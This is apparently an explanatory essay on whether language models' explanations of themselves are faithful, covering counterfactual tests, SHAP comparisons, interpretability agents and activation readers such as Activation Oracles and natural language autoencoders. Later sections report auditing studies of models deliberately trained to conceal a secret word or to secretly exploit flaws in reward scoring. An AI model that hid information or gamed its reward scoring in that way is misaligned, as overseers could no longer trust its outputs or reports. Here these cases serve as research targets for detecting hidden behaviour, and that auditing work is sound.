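An explanation can help an observer predict a model without describing how the model reaches its answers. Suppose the lender's language model refuses everyone from one postcode and doesn't use job status in its decisions. Nine in ten people without jobs live there, compared with one in ten people with jobs. When asked, the model explains that it refuses people without steady jobs.

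An observer who believes this explanation will correctly predict nine decisions in ten. If the observer had been guessing at random before, the normalized gain is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, far higher than any of the 18 models achieved. But the explanation names a feature that the model never uses, so an applicant who found a job and stayed at the same address would be refused again.

The choice of test cases therefore matters. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses cases from real datasets because artificial changes can produce impossible people, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after forty. But realistic cases preserve many of the correlations that let a false explanation predict well. We need an applicant without a job who lives somewhere else to tell the two explanations in the loan example apart. Swapping the genders in the dilemma worked the same way, because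 the stated rule and a preference for saving women then led to different choices.

Karvonen and colleagues search for such tests automatically. Their system finds an unexpected behaviour, proposes causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and samples the model many times. In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to describe a programming function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

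This is good evidence that the names misled the model, and it did not depend on asking the model why. However, it describes the model's behaviour, not the calculation inside it. Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" only in this behavioural sense. Similarly, if an explanation helps observers predict a model's answers, that is evidence that it describes the model's behaviour correctly, at least for cases like those tested, but much weaker evidence about the process that produced the answers.

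Even an accurate report about a model's internal process would not prove that the model had inspected that process. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal measurement is high. The rule's reports could be reliable even though it has no understanding of its own state.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

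A language model that could describe its own behaviour precisely should be able to give good counterfactuals. A refused applicant might ask, "How much more would I need to earn?" A useful answer has to be valid, meaning the model would approve the applicant at that income. It should also be minimal, meaning no smaller increase would be enough.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven language models on simplified data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset had two to four features and contained every combination of their values, between 1,600 and 1,936 in all. The researchers obtained each model's prediction for every combination, so they knew the smallest change to each input that would alter the model's prediction.

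When asked for a counterfactual without further conditions, the models usually gave valid ones, but with much larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 had a perfect score for validity, but when it had to change a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it gave the largest house in the dataset, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

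When the models were asked for the smallest change that would work, their changes were usually too small. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. o3's changes were valid only about 40% of the time, although the valid ones were very close to the minimum. No model found the exact minimum in more than 32% of cases in any dataset.

Unstable predictions do not explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the model's invalid counterfactuals failed under every wording.

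Harry Mayne was the lead researcher on both this paper and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, and the two results are compatible. A model can correctly report that higher income counts in an applicant's favour without being able to give the income at which its answer changes. The 2026 experiment grouped numbers into broad bands, such as ages 25 to 54, so predictors often needed only the direction of an effect. An applicant deciding what to do also needs the threshold.

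More recent work gives a more favourable result for text. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to change their own classification. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and most edits were small. But replacing "terrible" with "great" would change almost any competent model's classification of a review, so success on this task may show that a model understands reviews more than that it understands itself.

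The experiment also included a prompt that told the models to identify the reasons for their answer before editing the text. With this prompt, their edits more closely matched the words that people considered important, which made the explanations more plausible. But the edits changed the models' answers less often, so the explanations were less faithful.

### Self-reports compared with SHAP

Researchers can also run SHAP on the language model and compare the results with what the model reports about each feature. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) did this for four small open models that predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences.

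They asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, negative or neutral impact. They then calculated SHAP values for 250 cases per dataset, which required about 440 runs of the language model for each loan. They classed a feature's effect as positive if its SHAP values tended to rise as the feature rose, negative if the values tended to fall, and neutral if the correlation was between −0.1 and 0.1. Random guessing would have agreed with these labels a third of the time.

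| Language model | Agreement when giving only a label | Agreement when also giving a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models could not identify the effects of the features. Agreement was weak, but the comparison does not show which side was wrong, or even that both sides addressed the same question.

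The prompt was "What impact do you think this feature will have on the classification task?", which does not mention the model's own predictions. A model might correctly answer that higher profits make bankruptcy less likely and then fail to use profits sensibly when predicting. That is quite possible here, because the models predicted poorly. Qwen's average score was 0.551, and guessing would give 0.5. SHAP would then describe the model's behaviour correctly, while the model's answer would be true only of companies.

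The word "positive" is also ambiguous. For the bankruptcy data, the researchers defined a positive impact as one that makes bankruptcy more likely. A model might reasonably describe high profits as positive because they are good for the company, and the comparison would then count a correct belief as an error. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, used a clearer question, asking whether a feature would affect a loan application positively. It still reports frequent disagreement with SHAP, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

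The SHAP values could also be wrong. They depend on the comparison group and on how the method fills in missing features, and here they were estimated from only four random orders and five typical cases. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) add in *llmSHAP* that the mathematical guarantees assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models often don't. Other attribution methods cannot resolve the question, because they can disagree with SHAP. For one credit model in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the feature that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP.

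Reducing each feature to one label loses further information. If a language model favours applicants with very few or very many credit lines, the correlation between the number of credit lines and the model's decisions may be close to zero, and the researchers would class the feature as neutral. The model would then lose a point for correctly describing the feature as important.

A more direct test would be to ask the model how changing a feature, such as savings, would affect its prediction for a particular applicant, then make that change and run the model again. If the model answers that more savings would raise its estimate, but the estimate falls every time, its answer about that change is wrong. This test doesn't require using one explanation as the standard for judging another.

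### Using a self-explanation

In the July 2026 position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues consider self-explanations highly plausible and "questionably faithful", but potentially useful for helping people decide what to do. They suggest using these explanations to put the results of more faithful methods into plain language, give decision-makers arguments to evaluate, and present several points of view for discussion.

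The first of these is what a conversational explainer already does, and it needs the same checks on wording as any other narrative. The other two treat the text as an argument about the case, so its value does not depend on where it came from. If the text cites the applicant's lack of a steady job, a loan officer can check the records and consider whether this is a good reason to refuse, without knowing whether it influenced the model.

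The applicant often needs to know the model's real criteria, because someone who takes a job in order to be approved is relying on them. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Their proposal therefore still requires testing faithfulness, except where people use the text only as an argument.

They also doubt that the usual tests work. Many tests remove or change part of the input and check whether the answer changes, but a language model may change its answer because of a missing comma or for no apparent reason. This is a good objection to tests that run each prompt only once. Karvonen and colleagues reduce the problem by sampling 30 responses to each version of the prompt. They count an edit as changing the behaviour only if the behaviour's frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged only if the frequency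 moves by 15 points or less.

A lender could check "no steady job" in the same way. It would describe the same applicant with and without a steady job, word each description in several ways, and run the model on each version many times. If the model still refused the applicant with a steady job nearly every time, the lender should not give the missing job as the reason.

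## Asking questions about a language model's internal states

The lender tests "no steady job" from outside the language model, by changing the prompt and comparing the decisions. Researchers can also look inside the model. As it processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone running the model on their own computers can record or alter.

A language model has many layers. For every token, each layer updates a list of typically thousands of numbers and passes it to the next layer. The final lists determine which word the model writes. If the model refuses an applicant, whatever led to the refusal must have passed through these lists, but nobody can see a reason by looking at the numbers.

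Two kinds of systems let people ask about activations in plain language. An interpretability agent is a language model that turns the question into experiments on the network and reports the results. An activation reader is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer the question directly.

### Agents that run experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an early agent that answers questions about networks that process images. A user might ask what unit 487 in layer 4 of a network does, or when a classifier fails to recognise labradors. MAIA consists of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and a library of Python functions. GPT-4V writes a short program, then uses the results of running it to write the next one.

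MAIA often starts studying a neuron, a single unit whose activation is one number, by finding the 15 photographs in a large dataset that activate it most. If many of them show bow ties, MAIA can generate pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, or replace the tie with a plain shirt, and measure the neuron's activation each time. It can also send images to a new instance of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments, which reduces the risk that earlier results bias the interpretation of the images. MAIA logs the results of its experiments.

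Nobody knows for certain what a real neuron responds to, so Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons they had built. Some responded to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges compared MAIA's descriptions with those from MILAN, an older system that labels a fixed set of images without experimenting. The judges saw the correct description and chose MAIA's as the closer match 73% of the time.

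MAIA won 53% of the time against human experts who used the same functions. Despite this nearly even result, the experts may have been somewhat better, because they beat MILAN 83% of the time. The comparison is rough because the experts described only a quarter of the neurons.

MAIA was also used to improve a classifier that had learned to recognise four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against the same kind of background. MAIA experimented on 50 of the classifier's neurons and chose 22 that seemed to respond to the dog whatever the background. A new classifier using only those neurons was right 83.7% of the time when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original and 75.7% for one using 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method.

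Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needs human supervision, because it can favour its first idea or draw conclusions from too few images. Its image editor sometimes removes the wrong object or none at all.

### From image networks to language models

Later agents keep the basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA's library so that each program can reuse results from earlier ones. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA to label visual concepts. Its prompt for small models recommends testing only one to three images or edits at a time, which increases the risk of relying on too few cases.

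Agents that investigate language models often study features instead of neurons. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, finds these features, which are patterns in the model's activations that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. *SAGE* (2025) gives GPT-5 four separate roles: explaining a feature, designing tests, analysing the results and reviewing the explanation. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that finds text to activate a feature, then alters the feature's activity to see how the model's output changes. Both steps are necessary, because a feature could be active whenever an application mentions unemployment and still have no effect on the loan decision.

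KnowThyself, a chat system by Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025), lets people upload a language model and ask about it in plain English. Like tool-calling explainers for ordinary classifiers, it sends each question to a suitable analysis and puts the result into words.

It is hard to tell whether an agent discovered an explanation or already knew it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an agent with human experts on six tasks that involve explaining circuits (groups of components that work together). The agent seemed competitive, but the experts' explanations were already in the literature, so its language model might have memorised them or made an informed guess. The experts' explanations can also be subjective or incomplete. The paper proposes a test based on whether components are interchangeable, which doesn't require a published answer.

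### Models that read activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model, the reader, to answer questions about another model's activations without running experiments. Their training data contained conversations in which an assistant was given an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. They recorded the assistant's activations and trained the reader to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" The instruction determined the right answer. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers.

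In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) expanded the training to about a million examples. Their readers, called Activation Oracles, also learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive, and to predict the words before or after the recorded activations. Each reader starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will interpret.

The question to an Activation Oracle contains placeholder tokens, one for each activation. The software adds the activation v to the reader's own activation h at that position:

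h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. Rescaling v to the length of h gives the two vectors equal weight. The reader then writes its answer as usual.

In one test, Karvonen and colleagues tried the Activation Oracle on 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The word did not appear in the prompt. The Activation Oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining the models' internals. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, it equalled or beat the best method that used only prompts. However, about four in five of its answers in the secret-word test were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that Activation Oracles often answer even when confidence is low.

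### Descriptions without a question

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question as well. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The score is

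fraction of variance explained = 1 − reconstruction error / variance of the activations

The reconstruction score is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Systems score about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training, which uses summaries of text, and 0.6 to 0.8 once training is finished.

This reward does not require the descriptions to be true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. One language model split each description into claims and checked them against the input text. Another, given only the description, answered questions about the input, such as its topic, or picked the text's actual continuation from ten options.

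| Model whose activations the NLA describes | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the input | Questions about the input answered correctly | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The descriptions can be mostly false and still useful because they tend to get the subject right and the details wrong. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text is about Korean historical records, and the description names a chronicle that the text does not mention. Knowing the subject is enough to choose the right continuation, but a reader who trusted the description would wrongly think the text mentions that chronicle.

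When Lek and colleagues retrained three NLAs, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the reconstructions improved. A different reward, based on removing noise from activations, limited the increase and kept much of the gain in useful information.

### What another person can check

MAIA's summary can misdescribe its results, but readers can check it against the log. If MAIA reports that a neuron responds to bow ties, they can rerun its programs and look at the images. They might find that the image editor never removed the tie, or that MAIA tried only two pictures.

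If an activation reader reports that the lender's model refused an applicant for having no steady job, the sceptic has nothing comparable to inspect. Asking again only shows whether the reader is consistent. The reader is itself a large network and may need explaining as much as the lender's model does. Nobody can tell from its answer which part of the activation it used, if any.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering readers and found that simple rewording could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. They argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer, because a question like "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests what to guess.

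Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use two models so that users can see what an answer is based on. The first reconstructs the input text from an activation, and the second answers questions using only that reconstruction, which users can read. This approach recovered the gist of texts up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier method, and details up to 9.3 points more often. But the lender already has the applicant's prompt, and a reconstruction of it would not show how the lender's model used the information.

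### Where the answer may come from

The reader could reach the same correct answer about the missing job in different ways. It could detect that the missing job influenced the decision, recover the words "no steady job" from the activations and guess the rest, or rely on general knowledge about why lenders refuse people.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers provide any information that the input text does not. The test used a standard set of factual questions, such as what the currency is in a country named in the input. Two readers, LatentQA's method and Patchscopes, received only activations. Patchscopes is an earlier method that inserts an activation into a language model without specially training it. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the model received the input text but no activations.

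| What answered the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA's method, from activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, from activations | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model, from the input text | 64% | 68% |

Neither reader beat the ordinary model on average. The text and general knowledge are enough to score well on these questions, so a high score cannot show that a reader has learned anything about the model's processing.

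The readers were not given the input text, but they may have been able to recover it from Llama's activations. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from those activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary model, which did at least as well as LatentQA's method on four of the six topics. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this kind of recovery "text inversion" and notes that it makes readers hard to evaluate.

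### Four controls

Researchers can narrow down the source of an answer in four ways.

| Control | How it might work for the lender's model | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the input text | Ask about something that the prompt does not contain | The reader copied the answer from the text |
| Swap the activations | Ask the same question using another applicant's activations | The reader guessed from the question |
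| Plant a known fact | Train the model to refuse one postcode, then ask which applicants it refuses | The reader relied on general knowledge |
| Intervene on what the answer names | Alter the activity that supposedly represents the missing job | The information was present but did not affect the decision |

In the secret-word test, the word is never in the prompt, so the answer cannot be read from the text. Whoever judges the answer should not see the prompt either, because they may draw on it without noticing. In Lek and colleagues' experiment, the judge that answered questions from NLA descriptions therefore had no access to the input. Text inversion remains possible if the prompt contains the answer, so researchers should also test an ordinary model that has the text but no activations.

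**Swapping activations.** Lek and colleagues compared descriptions of closely related inputs, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how much more probability a judge gave to the correct answer when it had the matching description:

separation = log (probability with matching description / probability with swapped description)

A description that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero. After a few hundred training steps, the three retrained NLAs scored between 1.2 and 2.4, so the matching description typically made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as probable. The descriptions must therefore contain information specific to each input.

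Researchers can separate the effect of the text from that of the model's processing by keeping the prompt the same and changing the model. Swapping inputs cannot do this, because a new input changes both. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same prompt through a model before and after training it on bad advice, then subtracted the original activations from the new ones. An Activation Oracle given only this difference could help an auditing agent identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice. The oracle did about as well as an earlier method that needed adjusting for each task.

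**Planting a fact.** Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people, covering six attributes such as home country and favourite food. They then gave each model a prompt containing a person's name and asked a reader about that person. The attributes suited the names in one version and were shuffled in another. In a third, both the names and the attributes were made up. Below are the average scores over the six attributes for Llama 3.1 8B.

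| Planted facts | LatentQA's method | Ordinary model, from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the name | 33% | 15% |
| Shuffled attributes | 4% | 1% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

The reader did well only when it could guess the answer from the name. In a further test, Li and colleagues trained the reader on the made-up facts, but not the model it was reading. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but LatentQA's method gave the made-up answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers probably matched by chance, because the reader had learned at most ten values for each attribute. But they must all have come from the reader, because the other model had never learned the facts.

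Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on shuffled attributes with their more broadly trained readers. Accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to about 14% on open models, and it reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The readers had not learned the planted facts, and the prompts contained only names, so this is good evidence that some of the information came from the activations. The scores may be low partly because the facts were hard for any method to find in the activations.

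**Intervening.** The first three controls can show that information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The NLA's description of the activations at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words too, and used the NLA to turn both versions back into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activations at the end of the line.

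When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. It might also have made "mouse" more likely without changing any plan.

A second experiment avoided that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations, although the edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the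 researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Using answers as leads

Researchers who build activation readers do not usually ask people to accept every answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and testing them by other means. On this view, an activation reader can be useful despite many mistakes if it produces hypotheses that nobody would otherwise have tested.

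The researchers' best example is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. Russian appeared in the NLA's descriptions well before the reply began, and even before the mention of vodka in the message. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. The evidence for the cause came from the training data, but they might not have looked for it without the NLA.

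Claims about the general subject of a text are more often true than claims about its details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Researchers found these patterns in claims about the input, which they can check. Nobody has shown that the patterns also hold for claims about what a model believes or intends.

An agent can follow up the leads itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an auditing agent to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Other researchers had trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in the systems that score a model's answers, then taught it to secretly exploit those flaws. Agents with an NLA could identify this cause without searching the training data. A typical successful agent first got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, one of the planted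 habits, then found NLA descriptions that linked the habit to known flaws in the scoring.

The NLA may have identified the cause without reading it from the activations. The researchers had built it from the strange model, so it had been trained on the same fictional documents and could have been repeating what it had learned in training, as Li and colleagues' readers did. Running the same NLA on a version of Haiku that had not been trained on the documents would help determine whether it had, though the lead was useful to an auditor either way.

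How useful a lead is also depends on how much work it takes to check and on what less demanding methods would have found. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical. *AuditBench* (2026) gave agents various tools for investigating 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The agents succeeded most often with tools that organised ordinary prompting and did not use activations.
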